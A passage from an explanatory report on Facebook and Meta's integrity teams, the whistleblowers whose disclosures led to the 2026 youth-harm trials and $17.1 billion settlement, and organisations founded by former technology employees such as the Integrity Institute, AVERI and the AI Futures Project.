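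This measure also restricted growth, so the effect on growth alone can't explain why it outlasted the limit on invitations. The evidence for it was much stronger, and Facebook had publicly promised to keep it. Breaking that promise would have attracted attention, whereas few outsiders knew about the limit on invitations.

Integrity staff had other successes. By December 2020, a new process for reviewing fast-growing groups had led Facebook to remove 400 harmful ones, which had received more than a billion views. Platforms and outside researchers also got better at disrupting foreign influence networks before they gained large followings, according to Lawfare.

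Facebook staff reported that demoting repeat offenders had cut views of misinformation in groups by roughly 42 percent, particularly in political groups. But misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat, so people may have been seeing fewer group posts of every kind. Demoting political content also affected legitimate publishers. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines a period when Facebook showed people less political content and news became less visible.

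### Responsible Innovation

Margaret Stewart, a Facebook vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to look for possible harms in new products and features. Its roughly two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff advised product teams and consulted academics and users. Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, a year after Stewart had written publicly that she was optimistic about its work.

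Meta said it would be better to spend the money on issue-specific teams, according to IT World Canada. It also said most Responsible Innovation members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though it didn't guarantee them jobs. Cost is a plausible motive, since Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue as a public company and its shares had lost more than half their value that year. Responsible Innovation's job was to look for harms nobody had named yet, which teams dedicated to bullying or privacy have little reason to do. No public record shows how often product teams followed its advice, so it is uncertain how much protection users lost.

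### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers, starting in the United States, and rely on notes written by users instead. Meta would also allow more criticism of groups such as immigrants and transgender people, and show more political content again. Automated systems would look only for illegal content and the most serious violations, and Meta would act on less serious ones only if a user reported them. Kaplan, who had become Meta's top policy executive the week before, defended the changes on television.

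Zuckerberg said that the automated systems made too many mistakes and that the fact-checkers were politically biased. The classifier figures of 2020 give his first point some support, though Meta could have kept demoting doubtful posts without deleting them. Alexios Mantzarlis, who had helped set up the fact-checking partnerships, rejected the charge of bias, saying fact-checkers flagged more posts from the right because the right shared more misinformation.

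The political pressure had also changed. Trump, who was about to return to office, had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison, and the government was pursuing an antitrust case against Meta. Trump said "probably" when asked whether his threats had led to the changes. Ten current and former employees told Platformer that they expected much more harmful speech on Meta's sites. The integrity teams had grown when politicians and the public blamed Facebook for doing too little, and they had little protection once the people with the most power over the company wanted it to do less.

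Facebook used its integrity work as cover, but its fact-checking programme also had some effect. Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020), published in the same month as Horwitz and Seetharaman's article on the company's rejected proposals, advertised its "robust integrity team". It also listed the 2018 feed change among Facebook's efforts against division, although the company's own researchers had warned that the change rewarded outrage. In Coda Story's *The death of truth was by design*, the media researcher Emily Bell calls the fact-checking programme "at heart always a PR exercise". That goes too far, because Facebook showed fewer people the posts that fact-checkers rated false, and publishers wouldn't have lobbied so hard for exemptions from a programme that had no effect.

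## Social media whistleblowers, from internal memo to courtroom, 2020–2026

Integrity employees at Facebook could appeal a decision no higher than Mark Zuckerberg. From 2020 a few employees turned to disclosure channels, which are ways to get inside information out of a firm, such as through a regulator, legislature, journalist or court. By the end of August 2026 the company, renamed Meta in 2021, had lost two jury trials over harm to young users and agreed to pay state governments up to $17.1 billion.

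### Sophie Zhang's farewell memo

Sophie Zhang joined Facebook in 2018 as a data scientist working on fake engagement, such as likes and comments from accounts that pretend to be independent people. Largely on her own initiative, she began looking for politicians who benefited from it. People running the Honduran president's page had set up hundreds of other pages that posed as ordinary citizens and praised him. In Azerbaijan, the ruling party used thousands of pages to harass journalists and the opposition. Facebook made this easy by allowing each person only one account but any number of pages.

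Zhang reported both networks to colleagues, managers and eventually a vice president. Facebook took almost a year to remove the Honduran network and 14 months to remove the Azerbaijani one. Nobody seems to have vetoed her requests, but the investigators who could act on them had a long queue and gave small countries low priority.

Facebook fired Zhang in September 2020 for poor performance, and she accepted that she had neglected her assigned work. The company offered her about $64,000 in severance if she signed a non-disparagement agreement. She refused, and on her last day posted a memo of about 6,600 words for her colleagues. BuzzFeed News obtained it within days. Zhang had meant the memo to put pressure on managers from inside, and she did not tell her story publicly until April 2021, in the Guardian.

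Facebook removed the Azerbaijani network about three weeks after the memo leaked. The leak probably sped up the removal, though the investigation may already have been under way. The company disputed her account of its priorities and pointed out that it had taken down more than 100 influence networks. Both accounts could be right, since a company can remove many networks and still be slow to act in small countries.

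### Frances Haugen's copied documents

Frances Haugen, who had worked on the Civic Integrity team, prepared much more carefully. Before leaving in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network, most of which any employee could open. With help from the legal nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, she gave them to The Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress. The Journal began reporting on them in September, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October.

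Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had not worked on the research about teenagers. These points would have been damaging if she had been offering only her own opinion, but reporters could quote what the researchers themselves had written before anyone expected a scandal.

The best-known document was a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Two weeks after the first article, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. This was the quickest concession any of the whistleblowers won, though Facebook gave up little because the product had no users yet.

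### Why a safety concern became a complaint about investors

Haugen's lawyers sent the SEC at least eight complaints. The SEC polices financial markets, so it was an unusual place to report harm to teenagers, but no general federal law protects employees who report that a lawful product is hurting people. Congress has protected such employees one industry at a time, for example at airlines and nuclear plants, and had not done so for social media.

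A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. Two federal laws covered Haugen's situation:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other federal frauds or a breach of SEC rules. They can report it to a supervisor, Congress or a federal agency. The act doesn't mention journalists.
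- The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers a share of the penalty, as in Desiree Fixler's case at DWS, and double back pay to employees who suffer retaliation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its ban on retaliation covers only people who have already reported to the SEC.

Haugen's complaints to the SEC set public statements beside internal documents that seemed to contradict them. Suppose a researcher finds that a feature makes one teenager in ten anxious. That finding alone would probably not support an SEC complaint, because causing anxiety isn't securities fraud. But if the chief executive has told investors that the company's studies found no such effect, and the feature brings in a fifth of its revenue, the finding suggests that investors were misled about something that mattered to them.

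This approach has two drawbacks. A company can protect itself by saying less, as with greenwashing, and the SEC can fine a company for misleading shareholders but has no power to redesign a news feed. No public SEC case against Meta is known to have followed Haugen's complaints.

### Arturo Béjar's surveys

Arturo Béjar had more standing at the company than Zhang or Haugen, having been an engineering director who worked mainly on cyberbullying from 2009 to 2015. He came back as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021, partly because of how people had treated his teenage daughter on the site, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*.

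The team surveyed users about the previous seven days, and 13 percent of those under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in that time. Meta's published figures looked far more reassuring because they measured prevalence, the share of all content views that were of rule-breaking content. For most harms, that share was well under 1 percent.

Both measures can be accurate. As an invented example, if one view in 1,000 is harmful and a teenager sees 500 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one harmful post that week is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, assuming harmful posts are spread evenly. Prevalence also misses harms that break no rule, and a classifier may label an unwanted message harmless.

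On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, Béjar emailed the survey results to Zuckerberg and other senior executives. He wanted the company to set goals based on what users experienced and to give teenagers an easy way to report unwanted advances. He later said that Zuckerberg never replied. Béjar's contract ended that month, but he didn't go public until November 2023, when he spoke to The Wall Street Journal and testified in the Senate.

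Meta said that prevalence and user surveys measured different things and that it acted on both. They clearly do measure different things, but Meta's claim that it acted on both is harder to reconcile with Béjar's account, in which the company set its targets by prevalence alone.

### The disclosures of 2025

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published her memoir *Careless People* in March 2025. Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Within days, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and to retract disparaging remarks. He had to decide only whether she had probably broken a non-disparagement agreement, not whether the book was true. She had signed the agreement as part of her severance in 2017, although *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) dates it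 to her hiring.

The publisher had signed no such agreement and could continue to promote the book, which became a bestseller. Wynn-Williams could also still testify to a Senate subcommittee, and did so that April. But she was still under the order more than a year and a half later. In a November 2026 essay for the Guardian, she described rehearsing sentences in case one led to "the next legal letter". Wilkins reports that, according to her lawyers, Meta has monitored her public appearances, including ones unrelated to the book.

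SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep anyone from contacting the agency, and a private contract can't override a subpoena. Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims are also exempt from agreements to arbitrate future disputes. A former employee who has signed away the right to criticise the company can therefore still talk to officials, but the agreement blocks the interviews, books and speeches that might get officials interested. Zhang gave up $64,000 to stay free to criticise the company publicly.

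Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued Meta in September 2025 under Sarbanes-Oxley, a securities law, alleging retaliation for reporting serious security failures. He said about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that the company was failing to stop the takeover of more than 100,000 accounts a day. Like Haugen, he had to present a danger to users as a danger to shareholders. He argued that the failures violated a 2020 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission and that Meta should have told investors. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that he was distorting his colleagues' work. The Labor Department, which hears such complaints first, had dismissed Baig's complaint.

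In the same week, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified in the Senate about Meta's virtual-reality products. They were among six current and former employees whose allegations had reached Congress through Whistleblower Aid. They said that company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. They also said that a teenager in Germany told researchers in an interview that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, and that a manager then ordered the recording deleted. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022.

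The researchers dated Meta's tighter legal control of research to the months after Haugen's leak. If they are right, her success made the next disclosure harder. Zuckerberg had warned in October 2021 that criticism of this kind gave companies a reason not to study their effects at all. Liggett's general counsel had sought similar control over research by putting lawyers in every meeting about the company's safer cigarette. Courts have been less willing to accept this practice in Meta's case. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that the company couldn't use attorney-client privilege to withhold some communications in which lawyers had advised researchers on how to handle findings about teenagers.

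### The dispute over what the research showed

Meta mainly complained that the press had misread the Haugen documents. The "one in three" on the slide referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If half of all teenage girls felt that way, the finding would apply to about one girl in six. Meta also said its survey had covered 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, and that for 11 of them, more girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

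The correction was fair, but the reassuring results have the same weakness. The surveys asked teenagers to judge how Instagram had affected them, and people are poor judges of what causes their moods. A girl who uses Instagram to escape loneliness may say it helps, even if she would have made more friends without it.

Meta had also run an experiment, which is better evidence. In a 2020 project called Mercury, its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who left for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. It has said that the method was flawed, because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. That is a real problem, since participants knew whether they had left Facebook. But *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), an independent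 experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, had also found a small improvement in wellbeing when people left for four weeks, though neither experiment was about teenagers on Instagram.

By 2026 the argument had shifted to addiction. A Meta safety executive told a Tennessee jury that she couldn't "rule out" that Instagram was addictive for some people but had seen evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. Tobacco executives said similar things in the 1990s, but with far less excuse, because by then the evidence that nicotine was addictive was overwhelming. Scientists still disagree about whether heavy use of social media is an addiction.

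The states didn't need to settle that question to accuse Meta of deception, because a company can deceive people about a risk that science has not yet measured. They also accused it of unfair design and of collecting young children's data. In a 2024 ruling published by FindLaw, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed much of the states' consumer protection case to go ahead, finding that the alleged campaign of deception "fits readily" within their laws. Like Haugen's complaints to the SEC, the deception claim relied on evidence of a gap between what the company knew and what it told people, in this case users and parents.

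### The 2026 verdicts

The first two verdicts came within a day of each other in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had used their sites compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and Meta was to pay 70 percent of the total. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about child safety and set civil penalties of $375 million.

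A New Mexico judge then held a second phase of the trial without a jury. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mainly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). He also ordered changes to its products.

| Case | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Jury verdict, March | $6 million, including YouTube's share |
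| New Mexico, first phase | Jury verdict, March | $375 million |
| New Mexico, second phase | Judge's order, August | $567 million |
| Tennessee | Settled during trial, August | Share of the multistate settlement |
| California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey | Settled during trial, August | Shares of the multistate settlement |

The Los Angeles award alone was trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar lawsuits were pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much from Meta, the company would owe $12.6 billion.

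Tennessee's case, which centred on internal Meta documents (Hall 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center*), went to trial in July. The state's attorney general told the jury that employees had learned of the harm from the company's systematic research, but that the public "warning never came" (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). Béjar testified for four days, and a Meta lawyer questioned him aggressively about why he had become a whistleblower (Swift 2026, *Former Meta executive wraps crucial testimony in Tennessee addictive design trial*). The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm opened Meta's defence by testifying that protecting children also protected profits (Law360, *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*). Tennessee joined the national settlement before the jury reached a verdict.

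### Béjar's testimony in Oakland

The four-state federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, before Gonzalez Rogers. Meta had tried to keep Béjar from testifying, but the judge allowed him to, and he became the first witness. The Next Web's *Meta’s first witness told a jury the problem was Mark Zuckerberg’s culture* points out that he mattered more there than in Congress because the company's lawyers can cross-examine him in court, which gives a jury better reason to believe whatever testimony holds up.

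Béjar testified that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver safety and wellbeing features. He said safety tools such as Instagram's "quiet mode", which mutes notifications, were "designed to fail" because users had to switch them on. He compared this to having to turn on a car's air bag before every journey.

Meta's lawyer Brian Stekloff asked Béjar whether he or his teams had solved any of the safety problems they had worked on. Béjar said they had not, though his colleagues were well qualified. Stekloff was presumably suggesting that if capable people had failed despite having years to work on a problem, the problem was hard, and their failure didn't mean anyone was hiding a solution. Béjar said they failed because the company kept choosing growth. His example of default settings supports him, because changing a default takes no technical breakthrough.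 Stekloff's argument is stronger for harms such as bullying, because even a willing company would struggle to tell an insult from a joke between friends.

Meta also denied misleading anyone. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt told the jury that the company had been alert to the risks for teenagers and had tried to deal with them. Meta argued that the states had built their case on selectively quoted internal documents.

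### The August settlement

Meta settled on 26 August, during the trial's second week, without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately, bringing the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

About $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed, and Meta will pay it over ten years. Meta will owe the other $5.3 billion or so only if Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok each adopt similar limits for teenagers and pay about the same amount (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta called on both companies to do so, arguing that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. The argument is plausible,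 but the condition also protects Meta from losing young users to its rivals.

The guaranteed money comes to $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's annual revenue of roughly $200 billion. Even the full sum is only about three months' profit, as Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports. The product changes may therefore matter more. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones for users under 18:

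- A limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- No notifications at night or during school hours.
- No public counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- A better way to report harmful content, with a response to 90 percent of reports within six hours.
- The option of a feed that isn't personalised.

If the competitors join, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours.

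Several of these terms closely match what Béjar had asked for. The time limits are on by default, and the company has to respond when teenagers use the reporting tool. But teenagers still have to choose the alternative feed, and Béjar had made the same objection to quiet mode. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that this was a missed opportunity because few people change their settings.

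Béjar called the settlement a milestone but said that it "allows Meta to define harm". He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that it rationed teenagers' time without changing what the site recommended to them. Other critics think it goes too far. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology fears that checking ages will mean collecting more data about everyone, and that limits on sexual content could lead to censorship of material on gay and transgender identity. Some lawyers also argue that if a legislature had imposed the terms, courts would have struck down several of them on constitutional free speech grounds. Because Meta accepted them by contract, there may be nobody in a position to challenge them.

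An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can report directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations aren't binding. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, noticed that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The 1998 tobacco settlement, by contrast, opened the companies' files to the public. Parents may still need a whistleblower like Frances Haugen to tell them whether the settlement's limits work.

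Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal for 29 states on the day the parties filed it, after raising concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. States that had sued in their own courts, such as Massachusetts, needed separate approval. Meta has four to six months to introduce most of the protections for teenagers and a year to build its age-checking system. As of early December 2026, the first deadline is still a few weeks away, so it is too soon to say whether the changes have made anyone safer.

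### What the disclosures started and what the states obtained

Haugen's leak clearly helped to start the states' investigation. A group of attorneys general announced it in November 2021, two months after the first articles, and cited the reports about Meta's internal research. But attorneys general had already shown interest in May 2021, before anyone outside the company had seen her documents, when 44 of them asked Facebook to abandon its plans for a children's Instagram. Without her leak, they might well have investigated anyway, though later and with less idea of what to look for.

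Legal compulsion produced most of the evidence that made the cases dangerous for Meta. The states' claims relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through discovery, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Project Mercury, for example, which Haugen's documents had not revealed, became public in November 2025 through filings in a related lawsuit by school districts and others. Those filings also quoted Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, who testified that the company had suspended accounts for sexual solicitation only at the seventeenth violation. Meta disputed the filings' account of its policies. Jayakumar's account, like Joseph Weissman's at ExxonMobil, became public because lawyers questioned her.

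The states filed their main lawsuits against Meta in October 2023, two weeks before Béjar testified in the Senate, so his public disclosure can't have prompted them. But his 2021 email to Zuckerberg was valuable evidence. The states had to prove that Meta's leaders knew about the risks, and the email included survey results, which made that knowledge hard to dispute. Béjar could also explain to juries what the documents meant. An internal complaint that achieves nothing at the time can therefore become important evidence later if it is in writing, names the problem and goes to someone with the power to fix it.

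New Mexico's case depended less on whistleblowers, because its investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded what strangers sent them. The lawsuits also faced a legal obstacle in Section 230, a federal law that gives websites some protection from liability for what their users post. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the law didn't automatically protect a company from claims about the design of its own product. This ruling helped make the settlement possible, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026). Without rulings of this kind, even strong internal documents might never have reached a jury.

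Nobody outside Meta knows exactly why it settled when it did. Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media thinks it wanted to avoid the release of more internal evidence and keep Zuckerberg off the witness stand. The potential penalties alone would have been reason enough to settle. Meta estimated that the states' penalties could have reached $1.4 trillion, a figure the states never adopted, and another estimate put them at about $200 billion.

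Meta settled about seven years after the 2019 slide on body image and nearly five years after Haugen's disclosures and Béjar's email. That was faster than in tobacco, where the settlement came 15 years after Victor DeNoble's withdrawn paper on nicotine. But a 13-year-old using Instagram when Béjar wrote to Zuckerberg was about 18 when Meta settled, and too old for the new protections.

Zhang's warnings led to no trial, although her evidence was at least as specific as Béjar's and the activity she reported affected whole electorates. Hondurans and Azerbaijanis had no attorney general who could sue Facebook in an American court, and fake online support for a foreign president was hard to present as a fraud on shareholders or American consumers. The states could already address harm to teenagers with consumer protection laws and the power to demand documents, and their voters were angry about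 it.

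## Organisations founded by former technology employees

In January 2021, a month after Facebook moved its Civic Integrity staff into a larger group, two former employees began planning an organisation: Sahar Massachi, who had worked on Civic Integrity, and Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the company from 2016 to 2019. They recruited members, held a retreat in July to settle the mission (Brandeis University, 2022), and launched the Integrity Institute later that year. Unlike Frances Haugen, who had taken documents out of Facebook, Massachi and Allen wanted to share expertise without taking company documents.

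### The Integrity Institute

In *A note from our Founders*, Allen and Massachi compare integrity workers to city planners, who put in the speed bumps and sewers that keep everyone safe. They argue that integrity workers, like doctors and lawyers, owe a duty to people beyond their immediate clients. Few outsiders could learn from integrity workers, because those who left one large platform usually went to another. In an early statement, the Integrity Institute also warned that the profession was losing its first generation to burnout and career changes.

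The Integrity Institute offers free membership to anyone who has done about six months of integrity work at a platform, according to its *Membership* page. Members take an oath, join as individuals rather than as delegates of their employers, and stay members when they change jobs. The institute started with about a dozen volunteers and had 400 members by February 2024. Its *Research* page now describes a pool of more than 600 professionals from over 80 companies.

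The Integrity Institute has strict confidentiality rules. It tells people not to break their agreements with employers, and warns staff that a fact is probably confidential if it would help a competitor. Members can discuss general ideas, the news and anything already public, but they shouldn't reveal new teams, unreleased research or rejected products.

These rules let current employees take part with little risk to their jobs, and the Institute can still explain how a company should handle a given problem. But they prevent it from revealing how a company actually handles one, which is the kind of evidence that did the most damage to Meta in court, such as Vaishnavi Jayakumar's testimony about how Instagram dealt with sexual solicitation.

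### What its members published

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) may be the Institute's most useful paper for people still inside companies. Its first author, Tom Cunningham, had criticised Facebook's policy team in his farewell memo. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven platforms. They discussed what happens when a platform ranks posts by quality or by users' survey answers, as well as by predicted clicks and comments.

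In one experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls. After a month they saw about 0.4 percent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube found something similar when it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

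Companies typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A manager relying on such a test could reject a change to improve quality that would have paid for itself within months. Integrity staff can make this kind of business argument, which Meyerson's tempered radicals favoured. The case that users benefit is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect wellbeing or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect.

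Much of the paper's evidence on Facebook had become public through leaks. The Institute's rules allow members to discuss confidential information once it is public, so its cautious approach benefited from the bigger risks other people had taken.

### Effects on laws and products

The best evidence of the Institute's influence is the European Commission's citation of its work. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. The *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) advise companies to draw on existing best practices, including "the Election Integrity Programme of the Integrity Institute". Allen says in *European Commission Cites Integrity Institute in Its Elections Integrity Guidance* that more than 30 members contributed to that programme and that the Commission found it without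 prompting. The Institute commented on the draft guidelines in March 2024, but the draft already cited its guides, according to its *Comments on DSA Election Risk Mitigation Guidelines* (2024).

This counts as adoption, but it is modest. The guidelines recommend measures but don't require them, and the same sentence names several other sources. The guidelines also don't show that any platform changed its practice. The European Commission advises companies to keep election protections running for at least a month after a vote. Facebook roughly met that standard in 2020, but it had already switched off many of its emergency measures by the time rioters attacked the Capitol.

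The evidence of changes to products is weaker. In *A big announcement*, Massachi wrote in 2024 that Pinterest was changing its design decisions "thanks in part to us". Pinterest produced a field guide to non-engagement signals with the Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, but according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, the guide was meant to inform other platforms' decisions rather than tell them what to do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that Pinterest uses surveys to evaluate new ranking models before launch, the kind of practice the workshop discussed. But two Pinterest employees helped to write the workshop paper, and five of the seven platforms already used surveys, so Pinterest may have taught the Institute at least as much as it learned.

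### The Institute after the layoffs

The Integrity Institute grew while its members' profession was shrinking. In its 2023 annual report, it estimated that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of integrity and safety workers had lost their jobs since late 2022. The Institute became a place where they could find former colleagues and new work, and it paid some of them to write. It says that in 2024 its fellows published 20 reports and briefings, and 45 experts gave feedback on nine proposed regulations. The layoffs also led experienced people to join regulators, campaign groups and smaller companies that had never had such staff.

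Massachi left the Integrity Institute in 2024. He wanted to support American democracy in ways that didn't fit an organisation whose identity was "we're not advocates; we are scientists". An interim director followed, then a new chief executive, Alba Cruz-Hacker, who introduced herself to members in *A Message From Our New CEO* (2025). The Institute was still active in 2026, when it advised the US government on securing AI agents. Much of its recent output consists of responses to official consultations, and their effect is hard to trace.

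The Integrity Institute's founders paid for it themselves at first. On its *About Us* page, it now credits foundations and individual donors with keeping its work "independent of tech corporate funding". But it also offers commissioned research, lists corporate teams among its partners and, on its *Our Programs* page, invites partners to sponsor podcast episodes. It is unclear how much companies pay for any of this. The conflict of interest is far smaller than at Philip Morris's Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, but an organisation that hopes for a company's next commission has some reason to soften its criticism of that company.

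### Public campaigning

The Center for Humane Technology, founded in 2018, describes itself as an advocate for change. Co-founders Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin speak mainly to the public and to legislators. They argue that companies competing for attention, or racing to build AI, will neglect safety unless someone changes their incentives. This argument goes out of date slowly because it doesn't depend on current knowledge of what Google is doing.

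The group has since turned to AI, and in 2024 it published a framework for applying product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, to AI systems, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Areas of Work*. In 2025 two US senators, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill based on the same idea. It would let injured people, states and the federal government sue AI developers, but wouldn't prescribe what steps developers must take, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

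The Center for Humane Technology publicly backed the AI LEAD Act in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*. Its support doesn't show that it inspired the bill, since product liability is a very old idea and several other organisations also endorsed the bill. In July 2026 courts were still unsure whether AI models counted as products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which proposes state laws that would say they do.

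### Haugen after the disclosures

Haugen told the Senate in 2021, "I believe in the potential of Facebook" (Morris, 2021). In September 2022 she launched a nonprofit, Beyond the Screen, to look for solutions to the harms of social media. It planned an open database of the ways large technology companies were failing in their duties to society (*Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen launches nonprofit vs. social media harms*, 2022). In summer 2023, student fellows from Duke and Georgetown universities worked on a wiki that would list the harms of social platforms and ways to prevent each one (LoJacono, *Tech Policy Lab Partners With Beyond the Screen*, 2023).

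Beyond the Screen's website now lists a map of harms and remedies under "previous projects". There is little public evidence that regulators or companies have used the map. Haugen's documents had far more effect, but no outside project could supply more of them. After 2021 she was offering general expertise, which many other former employees also had.

### AVERI

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. He describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank working to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". He uses "auditing" to mean that independent experts verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with agreed standards.

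AVERI's first major product was a paper that Brundage wrote with more than 30 researchers and governance experts, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). It proposes four levels of assurance. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains that they run from limited to very high, and that auditors get more access and assess more thoroughly at each level. A customer could then see whether an audit was brief or deep.

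In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the case for auditing whole companies rather than individual models. The break-in at Hugging Face supports that case, because an auditor who tested only released models would have had no reason to look at how OpenAI monitored its internal tests.

According to The Decoder, AVERI hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits, since no law requires them. AI companies began placing outside evaluators in their offices in late 2026. But other groups had been asking for outside evaluation long before AVERI existed, so it is hard to say how much Brundage's paper contributed.

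AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of AI companies who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried". Its target was $13 million, enough to fund 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, a summary of the Fortune article. At that rate of spending, the money raised would last about 14 months. One donor is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain business if audits became normal.

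AVERI accepts no cash from frontier developers but does accept free use of their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). This is a sensible compromise, since anyone studying audits needs models to test, but a company could still withdraw AVERI's access.

### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo had more to gain from leaving OpenAI. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of AI progress that held up well, and OpenAI hired him for its policy team the following year. While he worked there he was "limited in his ability to speculate publicly" and a promised sequel did not appear, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the sequel that was eventually published. OpenAI may not have been the only reason for the delay, because Kokotajlo has also said he "chickened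 out" of predicting further ahead.

Kokotajlo left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* the next year. According to the group, it is funded by donations and, at organisations' request, runs tabletop exercises in which participants act out how an AI crisis might unfold. In 2026 it also published a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* and tentative proposals for American regulation. On 30 September, the group reports, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. Legislators were interested enough to invite him, but they may not act on his testimony.

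Anyone can check a forecast against what happens. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, and it has published several revisions to its timelines. Readers can therefore judge Kokotajlo by his record instead of trusting that he still knows what OpenAI is doing, which partly makes up for the loss of inside information.

### What former insiders gain and lose

Kokotajlo's case shows the most obvious gain, the freedom to publish. Former employees can also testify without risking their jobs, unless they have signed away the right to criticise, as Sarah Wynn-Williams had. And they can compare companies. An engineer at Facebook knows Facebook's experiments, but the Institute's workshop could compare them with YouTube's and find the same pattern.

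They can also tell outsiders what to ask for. The Institute drafted written questions for senators to send to technology executives after a 2024 hearing on child safety. It also produced a guide to the data that platforms hold, for researchers who can now request some of it under European law. Lawyers and regulators can make better use of their power to demand evidence if they know which records exist.

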